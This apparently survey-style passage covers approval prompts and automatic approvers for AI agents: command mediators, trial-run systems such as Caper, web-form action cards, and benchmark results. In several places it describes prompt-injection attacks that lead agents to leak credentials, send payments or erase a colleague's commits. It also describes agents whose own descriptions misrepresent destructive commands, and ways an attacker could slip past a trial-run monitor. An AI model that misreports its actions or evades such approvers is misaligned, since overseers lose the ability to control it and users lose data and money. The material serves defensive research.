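The prototype flagged 1,197 of the abuses (90.0%) and let the rest through silently. For 792 of those it flagged, the only finding was that the mediator couldn't analyse the command. An even larger share of normal commands got the same label, so it wouldn't help anyone recognise an abuse. A named danger is better evidence, since it was more than three times as common among the abuses as among normal commands.

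In the running example of 1,000 calls, 10 of them harmful, these rates would produce about 958 prompts, of which 9 would be for harmful calls. That is 0.9%, slightly less than the 1% of all calls that are harmful. About 91 prompts would name a danger, and roughly 3 of those would be for harmful calls. A person could reasonably give these 91 more attention, but would miss most of the harmful calls if they read only those.

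Developers would probably see fewer unnecessary prompts in real use. The normal commands come from thousands of tools that most developers never use, and each example counts once, however rarely anyone runs it. If a developer's agent mostly uses Git, npm and a few file commands, the mediator would need to handle far fewer tools. The abuses also aren't typical of an agent's mistakes, because people collected them for their usefulness to attackers.

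Both the silent passes and most of the unnecessary prompts depend on the mediator's trust list, which names the tools whose commands can run without a prompt if the analysis finds no danger. Of the normal commands, 83.4% were uninspectable only because their tool wasn't on the list. All 133 abuses that passed silently used tools on the list.

Adding a tool to the list therefore removes the prompts both for its normal uses and for any abuse the rules don't recognise. Removing the tool restores both sets of prompts. With an empty list, the user would have to approve every command, mostly with no explanation beyond "uninspectable". Weng concludes that a mediator that only analyses commands in this way can adjust this trade-off but can't avoid it.

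The 133 silent passes varied in seriousness. Of these, 85 wrote to temporary folders and 8 did harmless things such as creating a folder. Another 19 wrote files inside the project that would become dangerous only if a later command used them. The remaining 21 were clearer failures of the rules, such as passes for text editors that can start other programs.

Better rules can also reduce silent passes without shortening the list. When Weng added a rule for writes outside the project and made the prototype better at looking inside nested commands and at spotting commands that read passwords, silent passes fell from 15.0% to 10.0%. Weng also wrote 22 attacks to test the prototype, and none passed silently. Weng gives this result little weight, because an earlier version also scored perfectly on its own test cases but let common abuses through.

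### Giving the rules more to work with

An entry on a trust list records that someone trusts a tool. A record of what the tool does with each flag would be more useful, but writing one by hand for thousands of tools is a huge job. Caruca, a system by Lamprou and colleagues, automates much of this work. It uses a language model to turn a command's manual into a structured list of flags and arguments. Ordinary code then runs the command in many configurations inside a sandbox, records which files the command reads, changes or deletes, and derives a specification from the results.

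Caruca's specifications were correct for 59 of 60 commands. The language model only lists each command's flags and arguments, and it does so in advance, so hostile text in an agent's session can't affect the list. In that respect the specification resembles a wallet's descriptor. By default Caruca tries at most four flags and options at once, which covers nearly all uses in a large collection of scripts, but it doesn't vary the environment variables that can change what a command does. The specifications also mostly cover files and data streams, so they would help more with deletions than with uploads.

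With specifications like these, code can analyze a whole script. *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, by Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, describes SaSh, a system that simulates a script without running it, using symbols for unknown values. At the dangerous line in the Steam updater, SaSh checks whether the variable could be empty, traces its value back through hundreds of lines, and reports that the script may delete everything. Analyzing the full script takes 4.8 seconds, which is an acceptable wait before a risky command.

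SaSh found 115 of 116 documented bugs in 61 real scripts, while the latest linter found 42. It raised no false alarms on the corrected scripts. Its developers chose the kinds of error it looks for by studying these same scripts, so the score somewhat overstates how well it works in general. The 70 previously unknown bugs it found in projects such as PyTorch and Kubernetes are better evidence that it works on other scripts.

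Among other errors, SaSh checks for the deletion of important folders, including the user's home directory, which is what went wrong in the tidy-up command. A system like this could therefore catch some of an agent's honest mistakes. It is less suited to prompt injection, because by design it reports only errors that occur even under favourable conditions, and an attacker can look for the cases it ignores. SaSh has this limit because almost any script could do damage in some unusual environment, and warning about all of them would make the tool useless.

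### Reading a web form before the agent submits it

Web forms suit fixed rules better than shell commands because, like payments, they have named fields. In the browser built by Irshad and colleagues, code inspects a form just before the agent submits it. The code reads the recipient, the amount, the destination site and any file to upload, and displays them on a Verifiable Action Card. The card appears in the browser's own interface, where the web page can't change it. If a button labelled "Save draft" would transfer money, the card shows a transfer, with the recipient and the amount.

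The code also compares the form with what the user typed. It marks the action as elevated risk if the form has an outside recipient or an amount that the user didn't mention. It does the same if the user only asked for information and the agent is about to submit something. A marked card has a warning, and "Deny" is the most prominent button. When the agent submits the form, the browser checks that the recipient and amount still match what the user approved.

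Irshad and colleagues compared four conditions in 24 scenarios, of which 13 were attacks and 11 were ordinary tasks. Some of the smaller models ran only part of the set. These are the combined results of 293 trials:

| Condition | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
| :- | -: | -: |
| No confirmation | 78% | 80% |
| Prompt based on the page's label | 72% | 77% |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% |
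| Card, without marking page text as untrusted for the model | 0% | 77% |

The ordinary prompt hardly helped because it repeats a label that the attacker controls. In the last condition, the card still stopped the attacks even though the agent's model no longer received a warning about which text came from the page. The protection therefore came from the rules applied to the form rather than from the model's behavior.

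Without the card, attack success for individual models ranged from 68% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 100% for Qwen3.6-27B, which had only seven trials. The paper's abstract gives this range, but its introduction gives 80% to 100%, which doesn't match the results.

This experiment used a simulated approver instead of people. It refused every card marked as elevated risk and approved the rest. For the ordinary prompt, it refused only if the label contained an alarming word, such as "delete" or "pay", that was missing from the user's instruction. The 0% therefore means that the rules identified the attacks that the agents attempted, or that the final check stopped them. The experiment didn't test whether people would heed the card.

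That matters because the agents still reached the harmful submission in 76% of the attack trials with the card. If people refused only 13.6% of those submissions, as Anthropic's paid testers did with dangerous commands, up to 66% of the attacks would succeed. The final check would stop some of them even after a person approved the submission. People may well respond better to a card with a clear warning than to a shell command, but only an experiment with real people can measure how much better.

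The code wrongly blocked none of the ordinary tasks, but these were also easy cases, because the user had already supplied any outside recipient or amount that a form contained. A request such as "Pay this month's electricity bill" doesn't mention an amount, so the rules would mark a legitimate payment as elevated risk, and the simulated approver would refuse it. Irshad and colleagues acknowledge that their matching can raise such false alarms, and suggest tracing each value back to its source instead of comparing text.

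### When rules are enough

Rules are enough when the call contains the important facts and someone has recorded what its fields mean. If an agent calls `delete_record` for record 42, the client can print "Permanently deletes customer record 42" without using a model. Someone has to write the template for that sentence, and a hostile tool developer could write a misleading one. A registry of reviewed templates, like the one for wallets, would reduce that risk. For a file edit, the before-and-after comparison is a rule-based summary that shows every line that will change.

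Some shell commands are almost as easy to summarize. Code can reliably list the targets of `rm` when the paths are written out, or identify the machine that will receive a file. False descriptions do the most damage when the command deletes or uploads files, so a small set of rules for these commands could be worthwhile even if it covers few of the commands an agent runs.

Fixed rules are of limited use when a command starts another program. For `npm test`, code can open the project's configuration and print the script that the command runs. If that script loads thousands of lines of test code, the summary may not be able to describe what that code does. A rule-based summary is also unlikely to flag what matters to the owner, such as the database in the `legacy` folder, unless someone has written a rule that looks for "do not delete" notices.

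"Cannot tell" is a useful answer as long as it is rare. It gives people a reason to investigate or ask a colleague instead of treating the summary as reassurance. If it appears above most commands, people will probably learn to approve them routinely. A client could hide the label and show only named dangers, but people might then assume that a command without a warning is safe.

Summaries would be more helpful if they specified what the code couldn't determine. For `npm test`, the summary might name the script and add "Cannot tell which files the tests change". That is much more informative than "uninspectable", and someone who knows the tests may be able to supply the missing information.

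## What the command text leaves out, and reports from trial runs

Fixed rules can identify the script that `npm test` runs but often can't determine what it will do. A client can find out by running the command in an isolated copy of the workspace and recording the changes in an effects report.

*Shall We Approve?*, by Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), opens with a case where the text of a command is not enough. A user asks an agent to remove a project's build files and compile it again, and the agent proposes this:

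```
make clean && make
```

`make` runs the commands listed under a named task in a file called the Makefile. In one workspace, the task `clean` deletes only the `build` folder. In another, it deletes the source code and the `.git` folder, which holds the project's history. An approval prompt would show the raw arguments exactly, but they would be the same in both workspaces. The description "Remove build files and recompile" would be accurate in the first workspace and badly wrong in the second, even if the agent wrote it in good faith both times.

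*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. In 31 of them, part of the cause was an approval prompt that showed a command but not its effects on files. One agent tried to delete a file named `~` and deleted the user's home directory, the same mistake as in the earlier tidy-up example. The collection includes only cases that someone noticed and wrote up, so it can't show how often prompts mislead people.

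Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Approval Laundering*, compared 111 approval records with what the approved calls did. They sorted effects into six broad kinds, such as changing files and using the network. In 40 records, the explicit fields left out at least one kind of effect that occurred. Adding general knowledge of what each command does reduced this to 17 records, and adding the project's configuration reduced it to 13. In a separate test on 17 workflows, predictions made from configuration files before the run covered 93% of the effects on average. These categories are too coarse for the `make` example, though, because deleting `build` and deleting the source code both count as changing files.

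*GhostApproval*, a July 2026 report by the security company Wiz, describes approval prompts that named a harmless-looking file even though the agent's own reasoning had identified the real target. The model's text can therefore contain information that the prompt lacks.

### How Caper tries out a command

Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper that runs each shell command before deciding whether to allow it. The agent works in a container, an isolated environment with its own files, and Caper handles every command in five steps:

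1. It saves a snapshot of the container.
2. It runs the command in the container with the network switched off, while a tracing program records what the command's processes do. The agent doesn't see the output yet.
3. Ordinary code turns the recording into a short effects report.
4. A language model reads the report and allows or blocks the command.
5. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the changed files and passes the output to the agent. If the model blocks it, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

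Caper is therefore an automatic approver. No person read its reports in any of the tests.

The second step produces far too much material to use directly, typically about 62 kilobytes per command, mostly about programs loading their own components. The code keeps lasting changes to files, attempted connections, output, and any reading of passwords or keys. It also notes which files a process had read before it printed or tried to send something. Half of the reports were under one kilobyte. In plain words, the report on a script that was supposed to check a project's dependencies contained these facts:

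```
Command   python3 scripts/check-deps.py
Read      .env (a protected file of credentials)
Printed   165 bytes, after reading .env
Network   tried to connect and failed
Files     no lasting changes
```

The model blocked the command because checking dependencies doesn't require reading credentials or contacting outside addresses. Nothing in the command suggested that the script would do either.

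For small text files, the report also includes the lines that changed. For the `legacy` folder from the earlier clean-up, a trial run would list the deleted database and could show the "do not delete" notice among the deleted lines.

The model also receives the user's request, the command, and the earlier conversation with shortened tool outputs, which Claude Code's approver doesn't see. It is told to treat all of this as evidence and not to follow any instructions inside it. It is also told that a run with no visible network connection or credential access doesn't prove the command is safe.

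### Two benchmarks and a set of harmless twins

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on two sets of tasks. The first comes from *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) and has 716 tasks in realistic project workspaces. In some, a file or tool output contains hostile instructions. Others involve no attack, but the agent can choose a needlessly dangerous method, such as resetting a whole database to change one part of it. In the rest, a reasonable request would be harmful in that particular workspace, and the agent can discover this only by reading a warning there. Wu and colleagues used the 682 tasks that need only a shell.

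They built the other benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, from 13 small projects that Zhong and colleagues had written. The user asks the agent to run a particular tool for an ordinary job, but the tool also deletes or overwrites a file that the request doesn't mention. For example, a deployment tool copies a website to a staging folder and then replaces one of its source files with a comment. The harmful code may be in a readable script, a Makefile, a chain of scripts or a compiled program. These variations give 102 dangerous tasks.

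Each dangerous task has a harmless twin with the same request, command and surrounding files. Only the tool's code differs, and in the twin it does no damage. Blocking the tool in a twin is therefore always a mistake. Without the twins, an approver could score perfectly by blocking everything.

The twins also expose approvers that have too little information. If an approver receives the same input for a dangerous task and its twin, it has to block both equally often:

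P(block | dangerous task) = P(block | twin)

Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this for approval records. If two runs look identical to an approver but require different decisions, no policy, even a partly random one, can guarantee the right decision in both. A stricter approver prevents more harm in the dangerous tasks only by blocking more of the harmless tasks that look identical to them.

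### What Caper prevented

The table compares Caper to two of the six existing systems in the study and to having no approval. The agent in every row is GLM-5.3-Flash.

| System | Harm on SABER | Harm on YoloFS-Ext | Twins blocked |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | – |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
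| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Auto mode had the lowest harm rate of the six existing systems on SABER, and YoloFS had the lowest on YoloFS-Ext. Caper did much better than either. It blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous YoloFS-Ext tasks and the same command in one of their twins. Auto mode blocked the command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and 3.9% of the twins, as the equation predicts for an approver that can't see what the tool contains.

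The researchers ran auto mode with an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as the approver, so these figures don't measure auto mode as Anthropic ships it. Because they used the same model in Caper, the comparison isolates the approval method reasonably well. The two Claude Code rows are the fairest pair to compare because they use the same agent and surrounding program. There, replacing the built-in approver with Caper cut harm by about a third on SABER and almost nine tenths on YoloFS-Ext.

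The smaller improvement on SABER is probably the better guide to ordinary use, because Caper's developers designed YoloFS-Ext around damage hidden inside tools, which trial runs are especially good at finding. On SABER, Caper improved most over auto mode in code tampering (2.6% against 17.5%) and information leaks (4.3% against 18.5%). For data destruction, Caper's rate was 14.3% and auto mode's was 13.0%, so observing the effects gave no clear advantage there.

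The researchers also changed SABER's scoring rules after finding false alarms, such as counting a command as run when the agent had only written it to a file. Developers who adjust a test of their own system could favour it by accident. Caper still had the lowest rate under the original rules, at 9.0% compared with 16.0% for auto mode.

On SABER, the agent safely completed fewer tasks with Caper (48.6%) than without any approval (57.4%). Caper blocked nearly a quarter of the commands it reviewed there, but SABER has no twins, so it doesn't show how many of those blocks were mistakes. On YoloFS-Ext, the 1.0% counts only blocks of the command that runs the tool. Caper blocked some other command in another 20 of the 204 tasks, and at least four of those tasks were twins.

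YoloFS, a system from Zhong and colleagues, also runs commands on staged files, but it shows the changes to the agent, which can undo them. In the original test of 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the damage looked like part of the task. For example, one agent saw that a deployment script had deleted the source folder and took this for normal deployment behaviour.

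In Wu and colleagues' larger test, the agent never undid anything in 36 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and 33 of those ended in harm. This is good evidence that an agent shouldn't be the only judge of its own command's effects. But YoloFS is supposed to hold the changes until a person reviews them, and the researchers scored the files as they stood before that review. Their reproduction of YoloFS also left out the prompts that ask a user before a command reads sensitive files. The 35.3% therefore measures what the agent missed, and a user might still have rejected some of it.

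### Predicted effects and observed effects

Running a command takes more effort than asking a model to predict its effects, so the researchers tested whether the extra effort was worthwhile. They had GPT-5.6 Luna predict each command's effects and gave the approver that prediction instead of the effects report. The model could read the files that the command referred to, and the files those referred to, up to three levels deep.

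| What the approver read on YoloFS-Ext | Tasks ending in harm | Twins blocked |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The agent did harm in 4 of the 102 dangerous tasks with predictions (95% confidence interval 1.5% to 9.7%) and in 8 with observations (4.0% to 14.7%). The intervals overlap heavily, so the gap is too small to favour prediction. The approver blocked 63 of the twins with predictions and one with observations, a difference far too large to be chance.

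The approver blocked every twin that used a compiled program, which the predicting model couldn't read, and about half of the twins whose code the model could read. The researchers attribute this to the uncertainty that a prediction leaves. A separate explainer that reads a project's files makes the same kind of prediction, so it could easily attach warnings to many harmless commands. But the experiment measured decisions to block, and someone reading a cautious prediction might still allow the command.

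More surprisingly, the last row of the table shows that an approver that read only the command and its observed effects let through one harmful task, while the approver that also read the request and the conversation let through eight. The added context may have given the approver more reasons to excuse the damage. For example, when a user has asked for a deployment, a changed source file can look like part of deploying.

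If both approvers were equally good, nine failures would split at least this unevenly about 4% of the time. That would be moderate evidence if the tasks were independent, but they are variants of the same 13 projects, and a weakness in one project could account for several failures. Each system also ran each task only once, and the counts would probably change somewhat on another run because both the agent and the approver can respond differently. The gap between 8 and the 64 tasks that ended in harm under auto mode is large enough that it should still appear in a repetition, but the gap between 8 and 1 might not.

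The benchmark also favours an approver without context, because in YoloFS-Ext the damage always falls on a file that the request doesn't mention. The approver therefore rarely needs the request to recognise the damage. In ordinary work, people often ask agents to delete and overwrite files, and an approver that knows only that a command deleted `old_reports` can't tell whether the user asked for that. Anthropic's approver had the same problem when it received only the tool calls. The researchers report this comparison only for YoloFS-Ext, so it doesn't justify leaving the request out.

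When the effects report left out the changed lines, the number of harmful tasks rose from 8 to 14. The approver did about as well on deletions but missed more overwrites, because a file can shrink for many reasons. With a weaker model as the approver, adding observed effects cut blocked twins from 53.9% to 4.9% but didn't reduce harm, which went from 25.5% to 33.3%. Evidently, an effects report can reassure a reader who doesn't notice what is wrong in it.

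### Costs and limits

Caper is fairly fast and cheap for an automatic approver. The sandbox adds about half a second to an allowed command and a second and a half to a blocked one. The model's decision usually takes about three seconds, with or without an effects report. Model calls cost 1.9 cents per SABER task, compared with 1.7 cents for the same approver without trial runs and 0.6 cents for the agent alone.

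The projects in these tests were small. A ten-minute test suite would still take ten minutes in Caper, because Caper keeps the result of an allowed run instead of running the command again. If a person were approving commands, they would see each prompt only after its command had finished, so they couldn't answer all the prompts at the start and then leave the agent to work.

A rollback restores files, but it can't recall an email, a payment or a password that has already left the machine. *Cordon* (2026) likewise distinguishes local changes, which a system can undo, from external effects, which it has to hold back until someone approves them. Caper avoids the problem by switching off the network. The effects report then shows that a command tried to connect, but not what a remote service would have done in response.

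A command that needs the network also fails in the trial. Wu and colleagues suggest allowing connections to approved sites such as package registries, since downloads stay in the container and Caper can discard them. That would work for installing a package, but for deleting a customer record on a remote server, the raw arguments may be more informative than any trial run.

A trial can also miss local damage if the copy is incomplete. If the tidy-up command with the stray tilde ran in a container that held only the project, the report would show the loss of the container's nearly empty home directory, not the user's. In Caper, the agent always works inside the container, so it can't reach the user's real home directory. But a client that tries a command in a container and then runs it on the user's machine has to copy or mirror everything the command could touch.

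Running the command a second time is also risky because it may behave differently. *WalletProbe* (2025) tested ten cryptocurrency wallet extensions that simulate a transaction before the user approves it, and in all ten the real result could differ from the simulation if another transaction went through first. Caper is less exposed to this risk because it keeps the files from the run that the approver judged. It still can't observe what a program will do next week, or what the same script will do if run again with different data.

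These tests included no attempts to defeat Caper, since SABER's hostile instructions target the agent. An attacker who knew about the trial run could try to make a program run harmlessly during it, spread the harm over several harmless-looking commands, or influence the model through text that ends up in the effects report. Wu and colleagues acknowledge these possibilities and leave them to future work. The low harm rates therefore cover only mistakes and attacks that weren't designed to evade Caper, and a determined attacker would probably succeed more often.

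Caper also covers only shell commands. If an agent overwrites a configuration file with its file editor, the call already contains the change, and Caper leaves the decision to the client.

### When a person reads about the effects

*Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*, by Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, describes a tool called `try` that shows a person the results of a trial run. It runs a command against a view of the user's real files, holds back the changes and lists them. The user can then apply all, some or none of them. In one example, a language model has written a script to clean up its own folder, but when someone starts the script from certain places, it tries to delete everything the user can write to. The list from `try` begins with the deletion of `/home`, which is hard to misread even for someone who couldn't follow the script.

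Users of `try` often discarded a command's changes when it wrote outside the expected folder or affected more files than expected. Someone can apply both tests without understanding the command. This evidence, however, comes from the experiences of colleagues and students, not from an experiment that counted good and bad decisions. `try` also leaves the network on unless the user switches it off, and its developers built it to guard against accidents, not against malicious programs that know about it.

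Long lists of changes can overwhelm people, so Lamprou and colleagues added an option to have a language model summarise the list. The summary has an advantage over an agent's prediction because it describes what happened in the trial. But the model determines what comes first and what is left out, and its input can include file names chosen by an attacker. An approval prompt with such a summary would again show model-written text above the evidence.

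*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), reports the closest experiment with people. Each of the 80 volunteers used one of four interfaces to decide whether to approve six harmless and six forbidden actions. In one case, the agent was asking to send a file to an auditor. The user had said to send only summary totals, but the agent had built the file from the full invoices several steps earlier.

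| Interface | Forbidden actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Description and exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The above, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The consequence was a sentence explaining, for example, that the attachment came from the raw invoices and would go to the auditor. It didn't state whether this broke the user's restriction. People who saw it decided faster and approved fewer forbidden actions than people who had to work out the connection from the log. But after adjustment the reduction in approvals was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so the sentence may not have reduced them. The improvement from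 the first interface to the last was much larger, but the last interface also supplied the restriction and the history.

The sentences came from recorded history, not from trial runs, and all of them were correct. In a separate test, the program that would have to produce them missed or couldn't judge 13 of 120 forbidden actions. Hossain and colleagues warn that people might trust a confident but wrong summary too much, and propose testing this with deliberately false summaries. Also, half of the requests were forbidden, which would keep people more alert than a long run of harmless prompts.

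It is still an open question whether a person would use an effects report from a shell command as well as Caper's model did. In their survey of developers, Wu, Wermke and colleagues hypothesize that previewing an action's effects leads to closer review and better decisions, not only more confidence, but they leave testing this to future work.

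## Showing descriptions and arguments together

Whatever texts a client can obtain, its designers have to decide which ones go on the screen and in what order. Suppose an agent proposes this call to a developer:

```
Sync the branch
git push --force origin main
```

Git saves changes as commits. `git push` sends commits to a shared copy of the project on a server, here named `origin`, and updates the branch, or line of work, named `main`. Git normally rejects a push that would drop commits from the server's branch. With `--force`, it replaces that branch with the developer's version, removing any commits that version lacks. A colleague who still has a copy can usually restore them, if someone notices they are missing. The description isn't faithful because it leaves out this possible loss.

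An honest agent might propose this call because the developer asked it to fix a typo in the message of the latest commit, which was already on the server. Git treats the corrected commit as a new one, so only a forced push can replace the old one, and the project loses nothing of value.

A mistaken agent might have tried an ordinary push, which Git refused because the server had three newer commits. It might then have added `--force` because it mistook a colleague's commits for its own leftovers. An injected agent might have read hostile text in a bug report and be about to erase a security fix that the colleague just pushed.

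The two lines on the screen are the same in all three cases, so reordering them can't help the developer tell the cases apart. They need something else, such as their memory of what they asked for or a look at the server.

### Five arrangements

| On the screen | What a hurried reader takes in | What a careful reader can check |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Arguments only | A familiar `git push` | Each flag they understand, against their request |
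| Description only | "Sync the branch" | Whether syncing fits their request |
| Description, then arguments | "Sync the branch" | The flag, and whether the description accounts for it |
| Arguments, with an explanation on request | A familiar `git push` | The flag, and its meaning if they ask |
| Both, beside an independent summary | Whichever text stands out most | All three texts against one another |

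With any of the first four, a hurried reader would probably approve the push in all three cases. Approving is right when the agent is honest, but it loses the colleague's work when the agent is mistaken or prompt-injected.

n8n, a tool for automating workflows, suggests an approval message built from the arguments. The sample message in n8n's *Human-in-the-loop for tools* names the tool and lists its parameters, which n8n says helps reviewers understand exactly what the AI is attempting. According to *Operations AI governance* (2026), an official n8n skill also advises against replacing the parameters with a model's paraphrase. An attacker then has no description in which to put a reassuring sentence. A developer who knows what `--force` does, and who asked only for a bug fix, has good reason to stop. Someone who doesn't know Git gets no help at all.

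Amazon's cloud business, AWS, warns in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* that review becomes a formality unless people see the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the potential consequences along with the proposed action. The push prompt doesn't show the consequences. Adding the reasoning is riskier than adding the consequences, because a mistaken agent's reasoning would include the claim that the three commits are leftovers, and an attacker could shape the reasoning of a prompt-injected agent.

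A client can also show only the description by accident. In *Reading content of mcp tool calls*, someone who appears to work at Cursor confirms that a display change had removed the arguments of MCP calls from the approval prompt, including the database queries sent to a tool called `execute_sql`. The suggested workaround was to have the agent write the exact query in the chat before making the call. That text looks like raw arguments, but it is still the agent's description. An agent would usually copy the query correctly, but after a prompt injection it could write one query in the chat and send another.

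In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people approved somewhat fewer forbidden actions when the interface showed the exact arguments with the short description. About 20 people used each interface, so some of that difference could be due to chance.

Claude Code's example prompt puts the description above the command. This order works well when the agent is honest, since the reader learns the aim first and can check the command against it. But someone who has just read "Sync the branch" may see `git push` and `main` in the command, take the description as confirmed, and skip the flag in between. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* describes a similar problem in code review. Reviewers focus on the change they requested and miss the agent's edits to other files, which OWASP calls the most common review failure in agentic coding.

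Showing the arguments first and offering an explanation on request avoids that anchor, but people have to know when to ask. Most developers have typed `git push` many times, and one who overlooks the flag has no reason to want an explanation. The Cursor user who proposed an "Explain" button in *Add “Explain” to shell command approval (Run once / Allow / Skip)* also wanted the explanation to highlight risky patterns, including force pushes. For this command, it would be better to highlight the flag in the arguments, where people can see it without asking. If the agent that wrote "Sync the branch" also writes the explanation, it may just describe syncing in more detail.

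An independent summary can supply the missing fact. Before it shows the prompt, the client can fetch the current state of the server's branch and count the commits that the push would drop:

```
Replaces main on origin
Drops 3 commits that exist only on the server
Authors listed: Ben (3)
```

For the honest agent's push, the summary would list one dropped commit, with the developer as its author. An attacker can't change the count by steering the agent, but the author names are weaker evidence because Git lets people set their own author name. A separate explainer given only the command could warn that commits may be lost, but it couldn't determine whether the push would drop any. A trial run with the network off would record little more than a failed connection.

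Even an accurate summary can be out of date by the time someone acts on it, a problem that *Operations AI governance* raises for approval screens in general. If Ben pushes a fourth commit while the prompt is waiting, the forced push will drop that one too. Git has a safer option, `--force-with-lease`, which can refuse the push unless the server's branch is still at a specified commit. If the client calculated its summary from that commit, the developer's approval would apply only to the loss described in the summary.

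Three texts also take longer to read than one. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the interface that stated the consequence added about 17 seconds to the median decision, or about 14 minutes over 50 prompts. The extra time is reasonable for checking forced pushes but probably not for `npm test`.

AWS recommends reserving human review for risky operations. It also recommends using fixed rules to identify those operations, because hostile text could lead a model to rate a dangerous request as low-risk. A client could use the same rules to decide which prompts need an independent summary.

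Some software avoids the prompt altogether. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) includes the instructions for a shell tool that by default rejects `git push`, `rm -rf` and other commands it classes as destructive. According to the instructions, the model should not expect approval. The default blocks all three versions of the forced push, so the developer has to publish the corrected commit message by hand.

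### OWASP on persuasive explanations

OWASP treats misplaced trust in an agent's explanations as a security risk. Its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*, released in December 2025 (OWASP, 2025), has an entry called Human-Agent Trust Exploitation. Aikido's summary of the entry, in *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications*, lists forced confirmations, clear risk indicators and keeping persuasive language out of critical workflows among the recommended defences.

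Auth0's *How to Fix Five Critical AI Agent Security Risks* highlights another part of the entry, where OWASP describes the agent as an untraceable "bad influence" on the person who performs the final, audited action. A log of the forced push might include the developer's approval but not the on-screen description of the push as syncing. Storing the description with the decision would make the agent's influence traceable.

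OWASP's concern has some experimental support. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* found that deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) argue that people's tendency to overtrust explanations leaves them vulnerable to output that follows best practice for explainable AI. Banning persuasive language would not fix a description like "Sync the branch", which is neutral in wording but misleading because of what it omits.

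OWASP's guide to threats against agents recommends AI-assisted explanation summaries to help reviewers make faster, more informed decisions. It also warns that implicit trust in AI responses makes people less sceptical. In one of its examples, an attacker uses prompt injection to make an assistant replace a supplier's bank details with the attacker's, and the user pays the attacker. The summaries need protection from the same attack, because a manipulated summary could mislead reviewers. The guide suggests using another model to detect manipulated responses, and a client could apply that check to the summaries too.

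OWASP's advice is more consistent about showing the arguments:

- Its sample code for an approval request, as reproduced in Y-Security's *AI Agent Security Cheat Sheet*, returns the tool's name and its parameters, cleaned up for display, with no sentence from the model.
- The secure coding guidance from OWASP warns developers not to approve an agent's pull request from its summary or description without reviewing the full diff.
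- OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard is a catalogue of 191 testable requirements. Draft wording for it asks for approval requests that show the complete parameters without truncation.

The abstract of a talk at a November conference run by OWASP (2026) similarly warns that people may approve a clean summary while missing the full parameters. None of this advice rules out showing an agent's description, but showing only the description clearly falls short of it.

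### Labelling the description as the agent's claim

Claude Code labels a hook's reason with its source, and a client could do the same for the agent's description:

```
Agent's description (not checked):  Sync the branch
Command that will run:              git push --force origin main
```

In the label, "Agent's description" identifies the author, and "not checked" gives the reader a reason for caution. The client has to write this label itself and keep the agent's text from imitating or displacing it. Showing the description as plain text in a separate area of limited size would help. Weng's proposed mediator uses a similar label.

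A label only helps if people act on it, and Weng's evaluation involved no human participants. A simulated approver that trusted the agent's text accepted all 22 of Weng's attacks, as one would expect when the attacker writes that text. This result doesn't show whether a label would make people rely on the text less.

Some experiments on reliance suggest that labels may have a limited effect. Phone users approved more requests after reading a promise they couldn't check, and Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after seeing many prompts. People could easily stop noticing a label that is worded the same way on every prompt. It also gives people who can't read commands a reason to doubt the only text they understand, and offers nothing in its place.

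Researchers could test a label by showing two groups the same forced pushes, some harmless and some harmful, with the same description. Only one group would see the label. A useful label would reduce approvals mainly for the harmful pushes.

### Comparing two descriptions automatically

A warning that appears only when something looks wrong would be more informative than a permanent label. To produce one, a client could compare the agent's description with an independent one in four steps:

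1. Extract the claims from each text. "Sync the branch" yields an action and a target. The independent summary yields a push to `main` on `origin`, a replaced branch and three dropped commits.
2. Match the claims that concern the same thing, such as "the branch" and `main`.
3. Flag contradictions. If the agent had written "Sync the branch without removing any commits", the summary would contradict it.
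4. Flag omissions. The agent's description doesn't mention the dropped commits.

Omissions are harder to handle than contradictions, because a short description always omits something. The client therefore needs a fixed list of security-relevant facts that a description must include. It could then flag "Sync the branch" for leaving out the dropped commits without also flagging it for not naming the server.

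Extracting claims from free text probably requires a language model, which hostile text in the description could mislead. A client could avoid this by having the agent also answer a few yes-or-no questions in the tool call, such as whether the command can remove commits from a server. Ordinary code could then compare the answers with a rule-based summary. If an injected agent falsely answered "no", the code would detect the contradiction.

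If the client has detected that the push drops three commits, it can show that fact without comparing it with the agent's description. But a mismatch between the two is evidence that the agent has misunderstood the command or is misrepresenting it, which may be a reason to distrust the rest of the session. The comparison also helps the client select which prompts need a prominent warning.

How useful the warning is depends largely on how often it is wrong. Suppose again that 10 of 1,000 calls are harmful, and that all 10 have descriptions that hide the harm. Assume also that the comparison catches 80% of these mismatches and flags 5% of the harmless calls:

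True alarms: 10 × 0.80 = 8

False alarms: 990 × 0.05 = 49.5, or about 50

Share of alarms that are correct: 8 / (8 + 49.5) ≈ 14%

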